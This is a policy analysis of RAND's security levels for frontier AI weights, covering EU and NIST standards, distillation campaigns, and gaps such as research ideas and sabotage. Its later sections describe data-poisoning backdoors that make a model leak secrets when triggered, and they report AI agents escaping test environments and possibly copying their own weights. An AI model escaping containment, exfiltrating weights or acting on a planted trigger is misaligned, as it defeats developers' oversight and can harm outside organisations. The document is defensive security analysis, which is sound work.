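No developer appears to have published an independent verification that it meets any RAND level. Companies do describe outside checks, but these measure other things. OpenAI has ISO 27001 certification and undergoes SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an accountant tests whether a company's stated controls worked over a period of months. Such an audit can confirm that OpenAI limits access in the way it says, but the auditor does not try to steal the weights as a well-funded criminal group would. Google DeepMind says that Google's security infrastructure undergoes penetration testing, in which testers try to break in, but Google DeepMind does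 not promise to publish the results.

Anthropic's policy provides more opportunities for outside assessment. The company is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its security measures and stating whether it believes it meets its own recommendations for the industry. Outside experts must review the report if it covers a model that can automate AI research and omits information needed to judge the risk. They would then publish their own view of Anthropic's reasoning. In other cases, a review is optional unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, asks for one.

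Anthropic also plans to commission a third party about once a year to check whether it has kept its main procedural commitments. The review will not cover "substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could confirm that every Risk Report came out on time without assessing whether a crime syndicate could steal Claude's weights.

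## How governments and standards bodies use the levels

No government appears to require AI developers to meet a RAND level. The EU came closest in December 2024, when a draft of its code of practice for advanced models included SL3 as a benchmark for developers to follow, but the final version omitted it. In the United States, the standards agency NIST scheduled talks on SL3 and SL5 for a workshop in July 2026, then published draft guidance that uses neither. Other official texts share some of RAND's reasoning but don't use its labels.

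### Four versions of the EU code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable models on the market. These companies can voluntarily follow the Code of Practice to show that they meet the duties. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that the Act relies heavily on harmonised standards, which are sets of operational rules from European standards bodies. Companies can use the Code until such a standard exists.

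Independent experts drafted the Code over several rounds of consultation. The European Commission (2024) presented the first draft as a foundation for further refinement. The second draft is dated 19 December 2024 (European Commission, 2025).

| Version | Wording on security | RAND level |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | One measure covering both safety and security | Apparently none |
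| Second draft, December 2024 | Protection against well-resourced non-state attackers and insiders | SL3 benchmark, with SL4 or above encouraged against states |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Probably a security goal in place of a list of controls | Probably SL3 as a minimum |
| Final version, July 2025 | "Adequate" protection, with a goal that names the attackers | None in the main commitment |

The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) has the strongest wording. Companies that signed would protect their unreleased weights "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark". The drafters said they chose a level they believed appropriate because respondents had asked for more concrete measures, and that they expected feedback on it. But they preferred not to fix a list of safety measures, such as filtering training data, because it could become outdated or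 even counterproductive.

The drafters also wrote their own list of security measures. Companies would encrypt the weights with 256-bit keys, keep a register of every device that stored them, and run background checks on anyone who might gain access to them. Much of this overlaps with RAND's controls for SL2 and SL3. The list goes further by including confidential computing "once available and practical", which RAND leaves until SL4, and by covering unreleased algorithmic insights as well as weights. But it has no equivalent of RAND's two independent security layers, and it gives no number for its limit on direct access to the weights. The drafters described the list as incomplete, so a company that carried out every measure would still not have known whether it complied.

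The Code only encouraged companies to work towards SL4 or above against state attackers, and only if they expected such attacks. A leading developer could have expected Chinese or Russian intelligence to try to steal its weights and still signed the Code with SL3 protection.

The best evidence I have for the wording of the third draft is indirect.

 

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a sample policy for a hypothetical developer, draws mainly on that draft and requires security "meeting at least RAND SL3 security goals". For a model that could substantially automate AI research, the sample raises the goal to SL4 or above, with a note that nobody has yet developed the measures needed to meet it. The change from "benchmark" to "goals" lets a developer pursue the goal of stopping an OC3 operation with controls that RAND did not list.

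In the final version, companies commit to "adequate cybersecurity protection" that keeps the risk from theft or unauthorised release acceptable, and to a goal that specifies which threat actors their measures should stop (Future of Life Institute, 2025). METR (2025) revised its sample accordingly, replacing the reference to SL3 with protection against "threat actors". The revised sample also exempts a model from this requirement if people can already download a more capable one, which fits RAND's view that the right level depends partly on what is available elsewhere.

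Much of what SL3 covers is still in the Code. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the final chapter includes requirements on insider risks and physical security. However, the Code no longer has a common reference point. Like RAND's definitions, its security goals are based on which attackers a system must stop, but each developer proposes its own goal. Two companies with similar models could therefore set different goals, and the regulator would have to decide whether both were adequate.

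The drafting principles in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) may partly explain the change. They called for measures that were specific but easy to update, and that avoided unnecessary proxy terms. SL3 is specific, but its benchmark uses a list of controls as a proxy for the ability to stop a crime syndicate. The principles cannot be the whole explanation, because the third draft apparently still used SL3. Companies may have objected to the cost, or the drafters may have hesitated to tie an EU code to the work of a private American research organisation.

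### The NIST workshop and draft SP 800-239

The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. "High-security" is not a RAND level, and the term does not specify which attackers the standards should stop. NIST held a workshop on 22 and 23 July 2026 as part of its effort to develop these standards.

The levels were prominent on the NIST agenda. In one session, Thiergart was to present SL5 as "a new Overlay for Nation-State Secure Frontier AI Datacenters", followed by Aguirre on RAND's SL3 standard. An overlay adapts an existing catalogue of controls, here NIST SP 800-53, to a particular use. On the second day, another member of the SL5 Task Force was to speak about adapting the intelligence community's construction rules for secure rooms. Two government employees were also to speak in Thiergart and Aguirre's session, on NIST's own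 approach. They were Bennett Tomlinson of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that works with AI companies, and Yang Guo of NIST's computer security division. The agenda shows that NIST wanted to hear about the levels, but it is not evidence that NIST has adopted them.

Four days after the workshop, NIST opened a draft by the same two employees, Special Publication 800-239, for public comment. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) does not mention RAND's levels or attacker categories. Guo and Tomlinson start from high-performance computing, the supercomputers that scientists use for large simulations, because NIST already has a threat analysis and a security overlay for those systems. They then examine how AI data centres differ and what new threats the differences create.

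The result is a list of 14 threats and challenges, arranged by type rather than by the attacker's strength. It includes insiders, suppliers, malicious prompts, tampered firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls hardware) and the risks of training one model across several sites. Some entries need no attacker, such as silent data corruption, in which a faulty chip returns a wrong answer without warning. Guo and Tomlinson mention industrial spies and state-sponsored attackers, but do not estimate their staff, budgets or chances of success.

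Many of Guo and Tomlinson's solutions resemble RAND's, including Zero Trust, confidential computing and detection of distillation, but they differ in how much protection they require. Guo and Tomlinson note that some high-security data centres can limit the rate at which data enters and leaves. An operator that capped outgoing traffic at a terabyte a day would have such a limit, but a thief could still take a one-terabyte model in a day. Under RAND's example limit for SL4, 5% of the weights' size per year, the same theft would take 20 years. A comparison with supercomputers can identify a missing control but not how strong it should be, because that depends on who is attacking.

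The draft also covers less than RAND's framework. Guo and Tomlinson deal with the computing environment and leave buildings, power and cooling, suppliers and staff to a separate effort. RAND's groups for physical access, supply chains and human intelligence contain 15 of its 38 attack vectors, so a data centre that followed only this draft could remain exposed to more than a third of the vectors. The gap is somewhat smaller because the draft does discuss insiders and suppliers as threats.

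This seems a reasonable first step for a document meant to lay the groundwork for later guidelines. Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge that there are no established standards specifically for AI data centres. One challenge they list is sorting raw data, intermediate data and models by the security each requires, and graded levels could help with that. But the draft doesn't commit NIST to RAND's levels.

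#### How voluntary guidance becomes binding

Private companies can ignore NIST's draft for now, but that may change. In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein notes that federal contractors already have to implement SP 800-53 under procurement rules and FedRAMP. It expects that the new guidance could enter contracts the same way, and advises companies to comment on the draft to keep enough flexibility. The firm has some interest in stressing the stakes because it helps clients write such comments, but SP 800-53 is a real precedent.

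RAND's SL3 standard and the SL5 Task Force's draft both adapt SP 800-53. An agency could therefore write most of SL3 into a contract as a list of familiar control numbers, without mentioning RAND or needing a new law.

State legislation has not clearly moved towards the levels either. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to meet California's requirements, and the document gives no RAND level, which suggests that the state does not require one. According to Wiley Rein, members of Congress have proposed restrictions and oversight, and some states and localities have imposed moratoriums on building data centres, but a moratorium does not govern how well model weights are protected.

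Electricity regulation offers another way to make security binding. The Institute for Progress (2026), a think tank, proposed that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) offer data centres a faster connection to the grid if they accept binding security controls. The body that writes reliability standards for the grid had issued only a voluntary guideline, and the institute expected no enforceable duties before 2028. The proposed controls would protect the grid rather than model weights, because the institute is concerned that an attacker could damage the grid by switching a data centre's enormous demand on and off. RAND's levels would need considerable adaptation to fit that purpose. A similar offer could work for model security, because developers badly want faster connections.

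### Britain and other international uses

British policy has aimed to set a security baseline for AI systems in general. Between May and August 2024, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) consulted on a voluntary code of practice that would become the basis for a global standard. RAND published its final report two weeks after the consultation opened. AGORA's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) summarises the resulting code, which covers staff training, secure design, threat evaluation, protection of AI assets and safe disposal of data. These practices suit a hospital that buys a chatbot as well as a frontier developer, and the summary does not rank attackers by capability.

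Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also has its own tool for assessing important organisations, the Cyber Assessment Framework. A speaker from the University of Bristol was scheduled to tell the NIST workshop how his team had adopted it for a leading AI supercomputer.

Internationally, the levels seem to be used mainly as vocabulary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, uses RAND's title for OC3 attackers but sets no requirements.

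### Proposals for a data centre standard

Policy researchers have gone further than governments. IAPS, drawing on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, recommended a phased standard for AI data centres. The standard would first set out current best practice, and later phases would add enough protection to withstand the most sophisticated states. The phases follow the same logic as RAND's levels, and Asher Brass Gershovich, who co-wrote the proposal, later led RAND's study of algorithmic insights. IAPS wants NIST's computer security division to write the standard with CAISI, the defence and homeland security departments, the National Security Agency and industry.

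IAPS gives two reasons for starting soon. Companies are likely to spend too little on preventing theft, because some of the harm falls on national security and on competitors. It is also often cheaper to build security into a data centre than to add it later. A phased standard could lose that saving, because builders who see only the baseline may start construction before they know what protection against states requires. To avoid this, the agencies would have to publish at least the physical requirements of the later phases early, much as Thiergart and colleagues did for SL5.

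The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examined whether existing standards are adequate for securing AI data centres. It applied widely used standards, including SP 800-53, SP 800-171, ISO 27001 and SOC 2, to a data centre in which a single owner trains frontier models. Its main finding was that these standards were not designed for AI training, although many of their controls remain useful.

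One gap is the inspection of traffic inside a training cluster. Conventional security concentrates on data that crosses the boundary of a data centre, where a firewall can inspect it. Most traffic in a training cluster flows between the AI chips at very high speed, and that network has no comparable inspection point. The foundation also found that existing standards do not cover the protection of checkpoints well enough. Checkpoints are complete, portable copies of the weights that a training program saves so that it can resume after a failure. The foundation's list of gaps also includes the management network that controls the machines, where one break-in can spread across a whole cluster, and the signals that hardware gives off.

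The foundation recommended building on existing standards by starting with the SP 800-53 controls for high-impact systems and adding overlays for AI. According to the National Law Review, NIST is already developing control overlays for AI systems more generally, known as COSAiS, which should give organisations guidance on implementation. RAND, the SL5 Task Force, the foundation and NIST have thus arrived at the same method, although only the first two use the levels. A future American standard is therefore fairly likely to resemble parts of SL3, whatever it is called.

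### What a scale needs before it can be a rule

A security team can use RAND's levels as advice without defining every term precisely, but a company that could be fined or lose a contract needs to know whether it has complied. The definitions can't settle this, because no inspector can observe that a system would "likely thwart" an attack. The benchmarks are easier to check but leave important terms open. At SL3, for example, several people have to approve each full copy of the weights. If a training program saves a checkpoint every hour, it is unclear whether an executive has to approve 24 copies a day. A workable rule would probably need to explicitly exempt automatic checkpoints that stay on protected machines.

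The second EU draft proposed a numerical indicator for the share of "defined" access points to the weights that had the specified controls, with a target of 100%. A company that had listed 40 access points and secured them all would score 100% even if it had forgotten a 41st, which is the kind of mistake attackers look for. The drafters dropped all such indicators from the third draft and relied on reporting instead.

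Tests by outside attackers are closer to what the definitions describe. A regulator could require a test on the scale of an OC3 operation. One test would be weak evidence, because a system that stopped only half of such operations would pass it half the time. The same system would pass three independent tests about one time in eight. Testing becomes much harder at SL4, where the attackers have a state's capabilities, so for the highest levels assessors would have to rely mainly on inspecting controls.

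The RAND study by Mitch and colleagues sets out several ways to organise security assessments. In one, the government enforces standards on developers of high-risk models. In another, it authorises developers whose products federal agencies want to use. A third relies on an industry consortium that certifies its members, and a fourth on self-regulation with more help and intelligence from the government. The consortium could probably start fastest, but its members would be certifying each other. Government assessors would be more independent if agencies could hire people with the right skills, which is far from certain. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who drafted the final text urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff and to recruit and pay technical experts much more competitively.

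Public scrutiny can't replace an assessor, because publishing a detailed account of a company's defences would help a thief. For this reason, the second EU draft allowed companies to leave such details out of published reports.

Finally, rules need a process for updating them. The chairs recommended reviewing the EU chapter at regular intervals, such as every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases. If the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated, that length would grow about 34-fold in two years. Task length isn't a direct measure of the danger to a well-defended company, but two years still looks too long for details such as patching deadlines. Thiergart and colleagues call for standards that can be updated, and they explicitly describe their own draft as a first revision.

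### Arguments for and against naming a level in law

The main argument for naming a level is that it sets a common minimum. Google DeepMind's framework leaves room to wait for competitors, and a legal requirement would remove that excuse. A named level is also clearer than "adequate" protection, and it would give data centre builders a target years in advance. IAPS adds that a standard would let companies demonstrate their security to investors, insurers and customers.

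Cost may be less of an obstacle than companies suggest, at least for the largest. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage judged the most intensive requirements mostly feasible for big companies, though he did not think this made the draft satisfactory. He was assessing the whole draft, in which SL3 was one of many requirements.

Smaller companies are a more serious problem. The AI Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. The chairs expected five to 15 companies to face these duties, but warned that the threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for a security team of at least 24 people. At a company with 40 employees, that would be 60% of the staff, and the model they protected might be far behind the frontier. A law that named SL3 would therefore need a better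 trigger than computing power alone.

A law would also have to specify which version of SL3 it meant. RAND's 2024 benchmark and its 2026 standard list different requirements, and a reference to a fixed edition would soon be outdated. If the law automatically followed each new edition, a private organisation would in effect be writing it. A consensus standard from NIST or a European body would avoid this difficulty but take longer to produce. Tying penalties to the list would also strengthen the concern that companies will meet its requirements without stopping attackers.

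The most workable arrangement is probably for the law to specify which attackers companies must withstand and for a standard to specify the controls. A regulator could require the few companies at the frontier to withstand OC3 operations, and could accept RAND's SL3 controls, or an equivalent set, as one way to comply. Companies that follow the EU's final code already have to name the attackers they aim to withstand, but the code sets no minimum for every company.

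SL4 and SL5 are currently poor candidates for a general legal requirement. No one has shown that a company can meet SL5 while serving the public over the internet, so requiring it would effectively ban the commercial release of the models it covered. Some people might want that for sufficiently dangerous models, but legislators should then debate it as a ban. As a customer, a government agency that needs a model for classified work could specify and pay for SL5 at the facility running the model, without imposing the same requirement on everyone else.

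## What the levels do not cover

RAND built the levels around theft of the weights and left other assets to later work. A company could therefore satisfy a law that required SL5 and still lose its best research ideas or run a sabotaged model. Some of the later work now exists, and it shows which omissions are easy to fix.

### Research ideas

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use "algorithmic insights" to cover model design, training methods and ways of running models efficiently. Their main evidence that these insights are valuable is that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer two years behind on methods needs eight times as much computing power for the same result. A theft that closed the gap would have the same effect as giving the developer eight times the hardware.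 But the figure describes progress across the whole field, including published methods. A thief gains only what one company has kept secret, and nobody seems to have measured that.

A stolen training method can also stay useful for longer than stolen weights. The weights give the thief a working model immediately, but the method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it further. Someone who stole this method before it was published could have made each of their later models more useful. Building those models would have taken chips, data and engineers, so a small criminal group could probably do little with such a secret except sell it.

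The controls that protect weights do little to protect ideas because ideas take up so little data. RAND's example of an SL3 server releases at most 400 kilobytes an hour, so a terabyte would take about 285 years to copy out. A training program of 50,000 lines, at 40 characters a line, is two megabytes and would take five hours, and a ten-kilobyte description of its central idea would take 90 seconds. Most ideas would not have to pass through that server, because researchers also keep them on laptops, in documents and in their heads. Participants in the 2026 study said that even the attention mechanism, which is central to today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The study found no strong link between an idea's value and how easy it is to defend.

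Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on dividing knowledge into compartments. At level 2, teams informally share sensitive research only with people who need it. Level 3 adds formal compartments with code names and separate nondisclosure agreements. At level 4, encryption separates the compartments, so a spy who got a job at the company would reach only one area. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and some staff may have to live on site. Compartments could slow research badly, since researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Some conventional cybersecurity experts doubted that the most expensive physical measures were worthwhile, while most intelligence experts thought them essential against states.

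RAND had a good reason to leave out ideas, because the narrow scope made the scale usable. If the 2024 benchmarks had covered ideas too, SL3 would have needed compartments as well as protected servers, and companies would have found it much harder to adopt. Two years later, RAND reused the attacker categories and wrote a separate set of controls for ideas. A bare claim of "SL4" is still ambiguous, though. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish weight security levels from insight security levels, and companies should do the same. Weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them, so a company that wants to protect its ideas has to secure its weights first.

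### Sabotage

RAND's levels cover the confidentiality of model weights, which means keeping them secret, but not their integrity, which means keeping them free of tampering. RAND left out data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples in the training data to change how the model behaves, because it is less likely to be part of a theft. RAND also left out availability, so the levels don't cover an attacker who destroys every copy of the weights without reading any.

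Some of the controls also help against tampering. The rule that two people must approve changes to sensitive code makes sabotage harder, and RAND notes that a company could check the rest of its system against a protected master copy, as it does with its security software. Other controls mainly address what leaves a system. RAND's example server at SL3 limits what researchers can take out but not the code and data they can send in. At SL5 several people must approve anything that leaves the isolated network, but RAND does not describe a comparable review of what enters. Training requires terabytes of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish, including an attacker.

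Theft and sabotage also overlap more than the scope suggests. RAND points out that an attacker might get closer to the weights by manipulating a model that does a security job, such as spotting malicious network traffic. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also set integrity aside except where it affects secrecy, but they list a poisoning attack that would make a company's own model collect secrets and send them out when triggered. Such an attack on the weights would defeat a system's security level, yet the 2024 benchmarks do little to prevent it.

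Standards work in 2026 has started to cover integrity, as in the SL5 Task Force's draft and RAND's design for inference data centres. NIST also scheduled a talk by Erich Devendorf of RAND, "Integrity First: Receipts Not Vibes", whose title suggests that he wanted developers to keep verifiable records instead of offering assurances. But nobody appears to have published a graded scale for integrity to match the five levels.

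A scale for integrity would be harder to write. A testing team that tries to steal a file can see whether it succeeded, but nobody can yet reliably tell whether a model has learned a hidden behaviour from disguised training data. This is the best argument for RAND's decision in 2024 to leave integrity out, because a benchmark for it would have relied on controls that did not exist. The argument is weaker for basic measures, such as recording where each batch of data came from and who changed the training code. It will also weaken as companies use models to write code and train other models, since one act of sabotage could then affect many later systems.

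### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation is the training of one model on another's answers. It does not require the original model's source code or internal parameters, as Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* explains. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor who secretly distils another company's model gains some of its abilities without taking its weights. The competitor still needs chips and a model to train, and the copy usually falls short of the original.

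Distillation is within RAND's scope, unlike ideas and sabotage, because that scope covers "theft, copying, or mimicry of the weights". It is one of the 38 attack vectors, and RAND rated it as feasible for OC3 attackers, unlike extracting the weights themselves. SL3's rate limit on each account slows an attacker, and its monitoring across all users should catch one who uses many fake accounts. When the company detects an attempt, it should block the answer and, in severe cases, suspend the account.

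Output limits meant to keep a huge weight file in place barely affect distillation, which copies a model through its answers. OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of distillation in January 2025. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account. If each answer had 1,000 tokens, an account could collect its share in under two hours at 100 tokens a second, the speed RAND mentions when discussing limits. DeepSeek's roughly 150,000 exchanges would come to about 600 megabytes of text, or about 1% of the yearly output that RAND's example SL4 cap allows for a one-terabyte model.

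Monitoring worked better. Anthropic noticed synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, and traced some accounts to particular researchers. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. But when Anthropic launched a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic also found that the services reselling access replaced banned accounts with new ones, and that one service ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time. RAND was right to ask for monitoring across accounts, but a company that discovers a campaign halfway through has already supplied many of the answers.

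NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) later accused six Chinese companies, including the three Anthropic had named. The agencies said that the companies switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one, and checked the quality of the answers to detect countermeasures. Such checks would weaken RAND's SL4 measure of slightly altering outputs, because an attacker could notice the changes and go elsewhere. According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), foreign companies have also bought records of other people's conversations with the models. A developer's monitoring can't catch this, because the customers who asked the questions used legitimate accounts.

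These accounts come from interested parties. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports the export controls that restrict their access to chips. China's commerce ministry denied the agencies' allegations and said that the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector. The evidence that companies queried the models on a large scale seems fairly strong, but there is little on how much capability they gained, at least publicly.

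OC3 includes industrial espionage organisations, and RAND counts mimicry among the risks it addresses. Under a literal reading of RAND's definition of SL3, a developer whose competitors distil its model on this scale might therefore fail to meet it, even with every listed control in place. The public estimates that put leading developers near SL3 do not appear to count distillation against them.

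RAND's narrow scope doesn't excuse this gap, because that scope includes distillation. A better justification is RAND's warning that its AI-specific controls were less reliable than most of the others. It would be clearer to use the levels for protection of the weights file and report defences against distillation separately. Weight theft and distillation cause different losses, and a company that sells access to a model's outputs can make distillation slower and more expensive but probably can't prevent it entirely.

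### When the model is the attacker

RAND's attacker categories are based on the assumption that a person has decided to steal the weights. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which AI agents got out of their test environments and into outside systems. So a company now also has to consider an attack that starts inside its network with no outsider or disloyal employee behind it.

An agent that escapes a test environment does not necessarily take its weights with it. The model normally runs on one set of machines and sends commands to another, where the agent has its tools. An agent that escapes from the second set can act on outside systems, but it would need access to the first to copy the model. The levels do not cover the isolation of test environments, so a company could protect its weights at SL4 and still test agents in a badly isolated environment.

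RAND's controls on outgoing data would still help against an agent that tried to copy its own weights. A cable with limited bandwidth slows a program as much as a spy, so under RAND's example cap for SL4, copying the full weights out would still take 20 years. SL4 also includes a test that fits this threat well. The company places software beside the weights, where it tries to replicate itself and contact an outside address, and a team starts from the server holding the weights and searches for ways out. Protection is weaker at SL3 because the output limit covers only some interfaces and may be enforced by software, which a model skilled at hacking might be able to change.

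The same cap on outbound data, about 1.6 kilobytes a second, would do little to stop an agent from causing harm outside the company. That rate is enough to send several short commands every second, which may be all an attack on another organisation needs. To prevent such harm, the company has to restrict which addresses the agent can reach and what it can do there.

The controls on people transfer least well to AI models. Background checks and the threat of prosecution don't work on a model. Requiring two people to approve a change works because they are unlikely to both be dishonest. If each of two employees has an independent 2% chance of being willing to steal the weights, there is a 0.04% chance that both are. If two copies of one model approve each other's work, and the model has a 2% chance of being willing, the chance that both copies are could be close to 2%.

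AI tools can also leak secrets without hostile behaviour. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase might show an employee material from a compartment the employee isn't allowed to access. At level 4 and above, they would ban assistants that run on outside servers.

It is reasonable to defend the 2024 controls by pointing to their narrow scope, since many of them work regardless of who or what is sending the data. That defence is weaker for the attacker categories, which companies now use to decide what to prepare for. An AI agent with professional hacking skill and access to internal systems would fit neither description of OC3, and the same is true of a syndicate that has bribed a researcher. RAND could fix this without a sixth level by adding AI agents to the categories according to their skill and access, and by requiring human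 approval wherever the benchmarks call for more than one person.
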